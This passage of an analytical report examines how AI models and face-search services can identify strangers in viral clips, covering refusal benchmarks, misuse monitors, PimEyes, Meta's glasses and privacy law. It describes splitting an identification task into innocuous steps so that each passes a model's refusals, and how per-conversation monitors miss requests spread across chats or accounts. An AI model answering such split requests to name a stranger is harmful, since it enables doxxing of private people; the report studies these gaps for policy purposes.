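| Indirect identifiers | Recognise details that hint at identity, such as health or movements | 2.6% | 2% |
| Extraction | Read out a private detail | 2.7% | 3% |
| Localization | Mark where in the image a detail appears | not reported | not reported |
| Single-step matching | Judge whether images concern the same person | 11.2% (both single-step tasks) | 37% |
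| Single-step inference | Work out one detail from another | 11.2% (both single-step tasks) | 88% |
| Re-identification | Assign known details to the right person | 7.9% | 41–46% |
| Chained reasoning | Link several details in a row | 9.8% | 41–46% |
| Cross-modal association | Link text with images | 4.0% | 19% |

The published refusal table swaps the labels of the two single-step tasks. As printed, it shows GPT-5 refusing 93% of the English matching questions, which is impossible because GPT-5 answered 58% of them correctly. The labels for re-identification and chained reasoning may be swapped too, so the table above gives a range for both.

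Across the linking tasks, GPT-5 refused 45.6% of questions and Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, refused 0.51%. (Another passage gives 49.6% for GPT-5, which fits its scores slightly better.) Refusals count as failures, so GPT-5 scored 0.46 out of 1, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.87. GPT-5 was right on 91% of the questions it answered. GPT-4o refused 39% of the questions and scored 0.92 on the rest. GPT-5 and GPT-4o could both do the linking, and their low overall scores came mostly from refusals.

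These results only partly support the decomposition argument. GPT-5 refused linking questions far more often than requests to read a detail, so the second premise is false for some of the steps. However, a person can often do the linking without a model. GPT-5 refused 2.6% of requests to read a detail, so it would answer four in a row about 90% of the time, and the user could then compare the answers.

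Claude Sonnet 4 is a clearer example of a safeguard that covers only one form of the task. It declined to name Barack Obama from a photo, yet in *MultiPriv* it refused at most 8% of the re-identification and chained questions and none of those that linked text with images. It scored 0.81 overall. The people in *MultiPriv* were invented and their names appeared in documents, so Claude could link them without naming anyone from a face.

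GPT-5's refusal rate on linking also rose with the amount of computation it spent on a question, from 30% at the lowest setting to 50% at the middle one and 68% at the highest. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models named here from 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

The researchers compared refusal rates for different kinds of question, which shows where the safeguards are weak. They didn't split a refused request into parts and measure how many of them the model answered, so the comparison doesn't show how often splitting a task would succeed.

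### What invented people can show about real strangers

Using invented people in such a test protects real people's privacy and lets the researchers know every correct answer. A model also can't have memorised invented people in training, so a correct link shows that it can connect pieces of evidence. In a test with celebrities, a correct link could come from memory instead.

But the evidence in *MultiPriv* is much better than anything in a typical viral clip. The researchers supplied all of it and made the documents consistent, and many contain a name or an identity number. The shop clip shows half a logo and a bus, and viewers would first have to find a second record to link the clip to. *MultiPriv* deliberately leaves out database searches and the use of agents to collect information.

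The benchmark also has only 40 candidates. Picking one person out of 40 takes 5.3 bits of information, compared with 33 bits to pick one from the world's population. The benchmark therefore resembles the last stage of the search in the shop example, when viewers had already narrowed the candidates to 50.

Models did worst at reading the kinds of detail a clip is most likely to contain. GPT-5 correctly extracted 69% of the English details from identity documents, but only 19% of social details, such as employers and occupations, and 4% of details about locations and journeys. The scoring required an exact match, so some of the wrong answers may have been close.

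The refusal rates may not apply to real clips either. Models might refuse even fewer of the questions that viewers ask about a clip, because a jacket or a bus isn't obviously private in the way a passport or a bank card is. But an angry caption or a question about a particular person could make a model more cautious than a neutral test question does.

### Errors, effort and doing it by hand

One objection to the decomposition argument is that errors build up along the chain. If each of the four answers in the first example is right 80% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all four are correct is about 41%.

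*MultiPriv* has some evidence on this. The best model tested, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, got every step right in 80% of the English chains and 62.5% of the Chinese ones, although the documents were clean and complete. In the reported figures, failures were not generally more common at later steps, although the researchers write that they were. On the Chinese questions, every model failed least often at the last step, partly because chains that had already failed never reached it.

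Errors make correct identifications rarer, but they are much less reassuring about harm because a chain with a mistake in it can still produce somebody's name, as in the example of the second-hand jacket.

A determined person could do all the steps by hand, as viewers have done, and a model's refusal to read a shop sign won't stop anyone who can read it. But the model saves time. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their agents did in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours, using the same clues that a skilled person would notice. A fair test of a safeguard would therefore compare people who have a model with people who have only a search engine. Glukhov and colleagues similarly measure only what the model adds to what the person could already work out.

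Defenders of refusals can also point out that extra effort puts off casual users. Nobody in these studies measured how many people give up after a refusal, but suppose 90% do. If one person photographs a stranger on a train and asks a chatbot for a name, the refusal ends the attempt nine times out of ten. That is useful protection. If 50 viewers of a viral clip ask, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them carries on is

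$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995.$$

Refusals protect a stranger better from one curious passer-by than from an audience of two million, because only one viewer has to get around them and post the name.

### Judging the whole conversation

A safeguard that checks one request at a time may miss a harmful task split into steps. Companies can instead check the whole conversation with a monitor, a second model that reads the exchange and flags misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and a similar number of harmless ones. When set to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that read single messages caught 78% of the harmful tasks, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

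Attempts to identify a stranger may be harder to catch than the tasks in this test. In one of the test's examples, an agent writes an email to steal passwords, which looks bad even when read on its own, but a question about a bus looks innocent. The test also used conversations written by a single AI model and included no photos or videos.

A false alarm rate of 10% is too high for a popular chatbot. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is misuse. Out of a million conversations, the monitor would flag 956 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Blocking every flagged user would mostly block people with harmless requests, such as tourists and shoppers.

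The monitors also often raised flags at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful act and the completion of the task. The monitor that caught 96% of the tasks timed its flag well for only 17% of them, and the best monitor did so for 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag can be useful against doxxing, since nobody can take back a name once it is revealed. But it can also fall on a user who has done nothing wrong and would have stopped there. Many monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the model had refused at the first harmful step.

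A monitor could also try to infer the user's intention. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives the example of copying an image, which might be part of a backup or a theft. Monitors generally judged such actions better when they could infer the intention from several steps, though in rare cases the extra reasoning led them to judge a harmful action harmless. The purpose is fairly clear when a user writes that the person in the jacket should lose their job, but the monitor has much less evidence when the user is only curious or hides their motive.

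A less drastic approach is to limit how far one conversation can narrow the search. A model might name the city in the shop clip, which narrows the search to a million people, but decline to name the employer, because that would narrow it to 500. This is roughly the leakage limit of Glukhov and colleagues applied to a conversation. The tourist who asks one question would still get an answer, but the company would need a way to estimate how many people are left, and nobody seems to have tested one.

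### Limiting what agents can search for

A company can also restrict the search tools. If the model has never learned to recognise a stranger, an agent usually has to find the name on a web page. In the *AgentDoxx* test described earlier, the best setups with search named far more people than any model did without it, even though many of those people were fairly well known. Cutting off search would probably make a bigger difference for someone less well known, such as a shop worker.

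A complete ban would also stop agents from checking facts, including their own guesses about a place. A narrower rule could let an agent look up places and products but not people. That line is hard to draw, because a firm's staff page is about both the firm and the people listed on it. Journalists and people checking a landlord or a tradesman would also lose a useful tool. Anyone can still type the model's clues into a search engine, so such limits slow the search but don't prevent it.

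Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites could restrict bulk downloads and limit how quickly software can collect their data. That should help against someone trying to identify thousands of accounts, but it does little to protect one person in one clip, because the agent may need only a few pages. The researchers also think AI companies could watch for attempts to identify people, though they are pessimistic about blocking them. Their own method uses summarising, searching and ranking, which are among the most common uses of these models.

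### Comparing conversations and accounts

A user can ask each question in a new conversation, and a monitor that checks only one conversation at a time will miss the connection between the questions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes defences that keep a record of a user's past requests and block the account if those requests together amount to misuse. The paper notes that people may switch accounts to avoid this.

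Reviewing requests across accounts is meant to catch harmful tasks whose steps are split among them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that groups similar requests from different users as they arrive. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project. About 99% of requests go through with almost no delay.

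Brown and colleagues tested the system on simulated cyberattacks hidden among ordinary conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks, while the best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false alarm rate of 1.47%. The system still missed about a third of the attacks, and at that false alarm rate it would refuse something in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. They also report that its advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows. A popular chatbot would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every attempt to dox someone.

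Each simulated attack in that test had one organiser, so the requests shared a purpose that the system could detect. The crowd watching the shop clip has no organiser, and a question about the bus has little in common with one about the logo except the footage. The shared footage might be enough for a company to act on. It could compare fingerprints of uploads to notice that thousands of people were uploading the same clip, then have its model answer more cautiously about anyone in it. The company wouldn't need to decide which users meant harm or keep a history of each one. No published result shows how well this would work, and it would also make the model less helpful to fact-checkers when they most need to know where the clip came from.

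The other forms of review intrude more on users' privacy. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and a wider review requires a company to store and compare more of those interactions. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and most of them will never try to identify a stranger. A journalist's questions could reveal a confidential source to a reviewer looking for a stalker.

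Even a company that compared all its accounts would see only the steps people took on its own service, and nobody reviews what someone does with an open model on their own computer. Companies could close part of the gap by pooling their records, but those records would show who had asked about whom, and a leak would expose both the users and the strangers.

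## Limits set by face-search services, device makers, platforms and law

A chatbot's refusals don't stop people from using a face search site, filming with camera glasses, or posting a name they already have. However, a face search site can prevent a match, a device maker can make filming harder to hide, a platform can take down a name, and a court can order compensation for the harm afterwards.

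### The self-search rule

PimEyes, the face search site open to the public, requires people to search only for themselves. Blackburn (2025), a US senator who chairs a subcommittee on privacy, noted in a letter to the company that its terms describe the site as "intended solely for personal use". PimEyes once advertised searches for anybody's face, and according to the trade site ID Tech Wire, it did nothing to enforce the new rule when it changed its position. Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ‘ethical use’ of facial recognition search site* recounts that the owner later described a slightly looser standard, under which users may also search for people who have consented.

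PimEyes has admitted that it can't verify who is searching for a face, according to ABC17 News' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*. It knew that people had used the site to try to identify rioters at the US Capitol, and it called such breaches of its terms unavoidable. PimEyes has also claimed to detect unauthorised searches with an AI monitoring system, according to DeleteMe, a company that removes personal data for a fee. PimEyes doesn't seem to have published how many searches the system stops. The system can't be catching everything, since the Harvard students used PimEyes in their demonstration and TikTok users named strangers with it.

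PimEyes handled about 118,000 searches a day when it began to block searches for children, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children’s faces*. Even if 99% of those searches had followed the company's rule that users search only for themselves, 1,180 a day would have been for somebody else. When Blackburn asked about enforcement, the company replied that users agree to "self-search only and legitimate personal use". In a second letter, Blackburn objected that this answer shifts responsibility from the software to its users.

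PimEyes could enforce its rule by asking each user for a live selfie and comparing it with the uploaded photo. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, someone who uploaded a random stranger's face would pass the check about once in 10,000 attempts. But the check would give the site another picture of every user, and it would stop people from finding out whether an online date had stolen somebody's photos. PimEyes would presumably also lose many paying customers.

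Blocking searches for children's faces is easier because software can estimate age from the uploaded photo without identifying the uploader, but this doesn't protect the adult in the shop clip.

People can also ask PimEyes to leave their faces out of its results, and the company sells a protection service, which Planet Woo's *This face recognition search engine is creepily accurate* listed at $89.99 to $299.99. An opt-out can work for someone who knows about the site and acts before anyone searches, but it comes too late for someone who first hears of a viral clip when strangers phone their employer. People also have to opt out of each face search site separately, and the web pages with their photos stay online.

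Some face-search sites openly advertise searches for other people, mostly to customers who suspect a partner of cheating. For *Viral ‘Cheater Buster’ Sites Use Facial Recognition*, 404 Media tested services of this kind, which find a person's Tinder profile from a photo of their face and reveal the person's approximate location at different times.

### Regulators and companies abroad

European regulators have found face search unlawful several times, with little effect on the companies. In July 2020, someone complained about PimEyes to the data protection authority in Hamburg. By August 2022 the authority was arguing that it couldn't enforce a decision. In October 2023 noyb, an Austrian privacy group that keeps a log of the case, sent the authority Polish company records containing an address that PimEyes had used.

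On 30 April 2026, noyb sued Hamburg's data protection authority over its lack of action against PimEyes. According to MLex's *Noyb sues Hamburg data watchdog over lack of action against PimEyes* (2026), noyb says the authority considers PimEyes illegal but has only written it a letter, because the company's headquarters seem to be in Dubai. PPC Land reports that noyb's central argument is that an apparent offshore address doesn't excuse a regulator from enforcing European law. If noyb wins, the authority may have to issue an order, but a company in Dubai could still ignore it. Pressuring EU firms that process payments or host servers for such a site might work better.

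European fines have had little visible effect on Clearview, which has an address in New York. The Greek regulator fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete data (Biometric Update, *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*). In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million, with further penalties of more than €5 million if it didn't comply (Biometric Update, *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*). Clearview never filed an objection, so it lost the right to appeal, and its chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable" (Claims Journal, *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog*, 2024). The Dutch regulator also warned companies in the Netherlands that they may not use Clearview. That warning probably has more force, because the regulator can enforce penalties against those companies.

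The Austrian authority made a narrower decision, ordering Clearview to delete one complainant's data but imposing no fine or general ban. A noyb lawyer concluded in IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing* that Clearview's processing of a person's data seems to be illegal only if that person complains.

In 2022, Clearview settled an Illinois lawsuit with the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop offering its face database to most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States. An ordinary viewer who wants to identify someone in a viral video therefore can't use Clearview, though PimEyes is still available.

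### Meta's NameTag

In February 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Meta was planning face recognition for its camera glasses, possibly within the year. The feature, called Name Tag internally, would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026) quotes an internal memo that recommended launching in a "dynamic political environment", when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns. Meta planned to release the feature first at a conference for blind people. It had dropped a similar plan in 2021 over technical problems and ethical questions.

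Engineers reportedly considered two versions, one that would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's services and a broader one (PetaPixel, *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App*, 2026). Searching a smaller collection produces fewer wrong matches. At the earlier example's false match rate of one in a million, comparing a stranger's face with a billion others gives about 1,000 wrong matches, while comparing it with 500 contacts gives an average of 0.0005. The narrow version would therefore rarely name a stranger, correctly or incorrectly. The broad version would need a much lower false match rate, but Meta, unlike PimEyes, already has names attached to its users' photos.

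The US privacy group EPIC wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and nine states on the day of the *Times* report. In March, three senators asked Meta how it would protect people who don't use its products, as EPIC's *Senators Demand Answers on Meta’s Plans for Facial Recognition ‘Smart’ Glasses* (2026) describes. Two weeks later, 64 organisations called on Meta to abandon the plan. According to EPIC (2026), they sent their letter to the White House, the Justice Department and Ray-Ban's parent company, among others.

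On 4 June, *WIRED* reported that much of the system was already in the Meta AI app, which was on more than 50 million phones. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* summarises the findings. The app contained three AI models, which could detect a face, crop it and turn it into a list of numbers to compare with a database on the phone. It could also store faces it failed to recognise. Meta had added much of this in January but hadn't switched the feature on.

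Meta removed nearly all of the code the next day. Before the report, its head of communications had said "the feature does not exist"; afterwards he called it "purely exploratory" and said the company had made no final decision. Meta didn't answer *WIRED*'s questions about why it removed the code or whether it had already built a database of faces. In *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026), EFF credited public outcry for the removal. The timing supports that, but removing unused code doesn't commit Meta to dropping the feature.

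In August, the US patent office published a Meta patent on using face recognition to identify people and edit clips of them into a highlight reel (Cox, 2026, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*). Companies patent many ideas they never turn into products. The retailer Sunglass Hut tells customers that Meta's glasses have no face recognition.

Two parents and their children sued Meta in September. According to Kimery (2026), in *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, they accuse the company of extracting face data from Facebook and Instagram photos for NameTag and of using the photos to train image generators. They want to represent a larger class and are asking for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports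 that Meta told *WIRED* the suit is "without merit". It adds that Meta previously paid $650 million and $1.4 billion to settle biometric cases in Illinois and Texas. The new suit also relies on California's rights to privacy and publicity, according to a press release from the parents' lawyers in the Orange Leader, a Texas newspaper.

In a separate case, users of Meta's glasses sued the company in March, alleging that it sent footage to contractors who viewed and labelled it for AI training. On 31 August they added claims for bystanders, who could not have agreed to this even if they had noticed the camera. Meta says it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them (Hong, *‘Feeding the beast’*, 2026). By late September, users had also sued Meta over intimate footage (MediaPost, *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses*, 2026). If the bystanders win, people who appear in someone else's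 recording will have a stronger claim against the company that processes it, but the case doesn't address viewers who name them.

### Recording lights and bans on glasses

Meta's glasses have a white light that blinks while they record. Meta (2026) explains that the light has no off switch and that the camera stops working if the glasses detect that the light is covered. Horne (2026) noted in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that by June people were physically disabling the light. Meta responded with an update that also turns off the camera if the glasses detect damage to the light, and it takes legal action against people who sell such modifications.

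The light on Meta's smart glasses comes on when the wearer captures something to save. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) distinguishes this from AI features that use the camera in the moment, such as helping someone find their keys. Face recognition could also work without saving a video, so the light might not warn the person being identified. Constantin's *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (2026) reports that Meta is also testing glasses with always-on sensors that would keep the light off.

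A warning light may let a bystander object or walk away, but it can't stop anyone from identifying the bystander later. Phones don't have such a light, and the creator of the "joybait" clip used a phone to photograph the stranger's face.

Some institutions have banned smart glasses. Since 20 July, New York has barred them, including prescription frames with a camera, from all 1,240 of its courts. Constantin notes that the ban also applies to lawyers and court staff. Visitors must hand over their glasses at the door, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026). Courts in England and Wales also prohibit them, and Norway's government plans a temporary ban in parks, museums, shopping centres and other places where people gather. By mid-November, Parvez's list in *Some places have already banned AI glasses* (2026) had grown to include schools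 and theatres as well as courtrooms.

In October, the European Data Protection Board told manufacturers to give bystanders unmissable warnings of recording, as PYMNTS's *Governments Draw the Line on Where AI Glasses Can Go* (2026) reports. California's governor, by contrast, vetoed a bill to penalise people who use smart glasses to record others without permission in places generally considered private, according to LAist's *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (2026).

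A courtroom ban on smart glasses has a narrow purpose, such as protecting witnesses and jurors, and guards can enforce it at the entrance. A ban would be harder to enforce in a park or a corner shop, where nobody checks visitors' glasses. Even if it were fully enforced, customers could still film an argument on their phones. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, argues that governments should punish misuse under existing laws and pass a general federal privacy law instead of restricting one device. That approach would also apply to phones, but it depends on existing laws covering the misuse. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thinks US privacy law protects the people wearing the glasses rather than the people they film.

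### What platforms remove

Platforms generally allow people to film strangers in public, and their rules on personal information protect addresses better than names. X forbids users to post someone's home address or phone number without permission, but its 2021 policy, published when the site was still called Twitter, didn't treat a person's name or place of employment as private. Viewers of the shop clip are looking for those two facts. In 2024, X banned revealing the real names behind anonymous accounts, but that rule protects X users who hide their names, and the person in the jacket may not have an account.

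TikTok's guidelines can protect details even if the person has published them, though the company at first left up the 2023 account that named strangers. In 2022, Meta similarly agreed to stop allowing posts of private home addresses on Facebook and Instagram just because the addresses were publicly available.

Platforms usually act after somebody complains, which works poorly for viral clips. YouTube's privacy procedure normally requires a complaint from the person in the video, who must be identifiable, and it may give the uploader 48 hours to respond. The invented clip reached two million people by evening. The person in a clip may also not know it exists, as in many of the videos Gilbert and colleagues studied.

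Software can look for phone numbers and street addresses because they have a recognisable form. Names are harder to screen because a comment that accuses a stranger can look just like one that greets a friend. Platforms can also punish the wrong person. After the Minneapolis shooting, Meta removed the account of the Missouri shop owner whom users had misidentified as the agent.

### What the laws cover

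| Law | Company | Person who searches | Person who posts | Identification without biometrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, scraping ban | Yes | Generally not, if acting privately | No | No |
| GDPR | Yes, though hard to enforce abroad | Often exempt if the search stays private | Usually, with exceptions for journalism | Yes |
| Illinois biometric privacy act | Yes | Possibly | Not for posting a name | No |
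| US anti-doxxing laws | Rarely | No | Yes, usually if they intend harm | Yes |

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage. Violators risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The prohibited practice fits the way PimEyes and Clearview collect photos, but enforcement against a company in Dubai faces the same obstacle as before. The ban does not apply to a viewer who recognises the logo on the stranger's jacket.

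The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a name, whether it was worked out from a uniform or found through a face search. Face data used to identify someone gets extra protection. But the law exempts "purely personal or household activity", which probably covers many viewers who look up a stranger and tell nobody.

The household exemption in EU data protection law generally ends when someone makes the result public. In 2003, the EU's highest court ruled that a Swedish church volunteer who described her colleagues on a public web page couldn't rely on the exemption. Regulators sometimes act against individuals. In 2021, Spain's data protection authority fined a private person €1,500 for publishing someone's personal data on a website. Such a fine might deter one poster, but it is a slow remedy when hundreds of accounts repeat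 a name within hours.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires private organisations to get written consent before they collect scans of face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 in damages without waiting for a regulator, and the parents are seeking these amounts from Meta. At $1,000 each, a negligence case with 100,000 successful plaintiffs could cost a company $100 million. The act also applies to individuals, so someone who ran their own face recognition software might be liable. It is less clear whether someone who only uploads a photo to PimEyes collects face data. The act doesn't cover names that viewers get from a badge or a former colleague.

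US anti-doxxing laws focus on the person who posts. An Illinois law in force since 2024 lets victims sue, but they must show that the poster intended harm or harassment, that the poster at least recklessly ignored a likely risk of death, injury or stalking, and that serious harm followed. California makes it a crime to post identifying information to provoke harassment by others.

These conditions are hard to meet when many people each do part of the identification. One viewer may post the employer out of curiosity, another may add the name, and a third may urge people to phone the firm. Only the third has clearly shown an intention to harass, and by then the name is already public. Dividing the work this way helps people get around a model's safeguards and makes it harder to hold any one of them responsible.

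### Free speech and naming officials

The strict conditions in these laws partly reflect the US Constitution. The Supreme Court has held since the 1970s that states can rarely punish someone for publishing true, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance. An argument at a shop counter may not qualify, but a judge would have to decide case by case. In 2003, a federal court struck down a Washington State law against publishing police officers' personal details with intent to harm or intimidate them.

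Clearview has argued that collecting public photos is also protected speech. In 2021, an Illinois judge agreed that the First Amendment partly protects Clearview's work but let the ACLU's case continue, because the state could still require consent for scanning faces. Laws against collecting face data therefore seem easier to defend in court than laws against publishing a name, and they can stop a company before anyone has been exposed.

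The objection to restrictions is strongest when the people being named are officials. In her letter to PimEyes, Blackburn argued that activists who used the site to name federal officers and publish their photos were endangering the officers and their relatives. The activists' argument is that the public can't hold a masked officer to account without knowing who the officer is. PimEyes's self-search rule treats their searches the same as a stalker's.

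US federal law makes it a crime to publish certain officials' home addresses or phone numbers with intent to threaten them, but it doesn't cover publishing their names. In 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill that would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or an immigration operation. European law also leaves some room for naming officials. In 2019, the EU's highest court considered the case of a man who had filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube. It held that data protection law applied to him but that he might qualify for its journalism exception, even though he wasn't a professional journalist.

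A rule that protects home addresses but not names works fairly well for officials, whose names the public may need to complain or sue. It works badly for the person in the shop clip, who could lose their job once their name and employer are known. A law could instead distinguish between them by whether the person was exercising public power, though courts would still have to decide cases in between, such as an off-duty police officer arguing with a cashier.

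None of this does much to help someone the crowd mistakes for an official. The Missouri shop owner could sue for defamation, and as a private person he would generally have to prove only that a poster was careless about the truth. But he would first have to find the people behind the accounts, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post.
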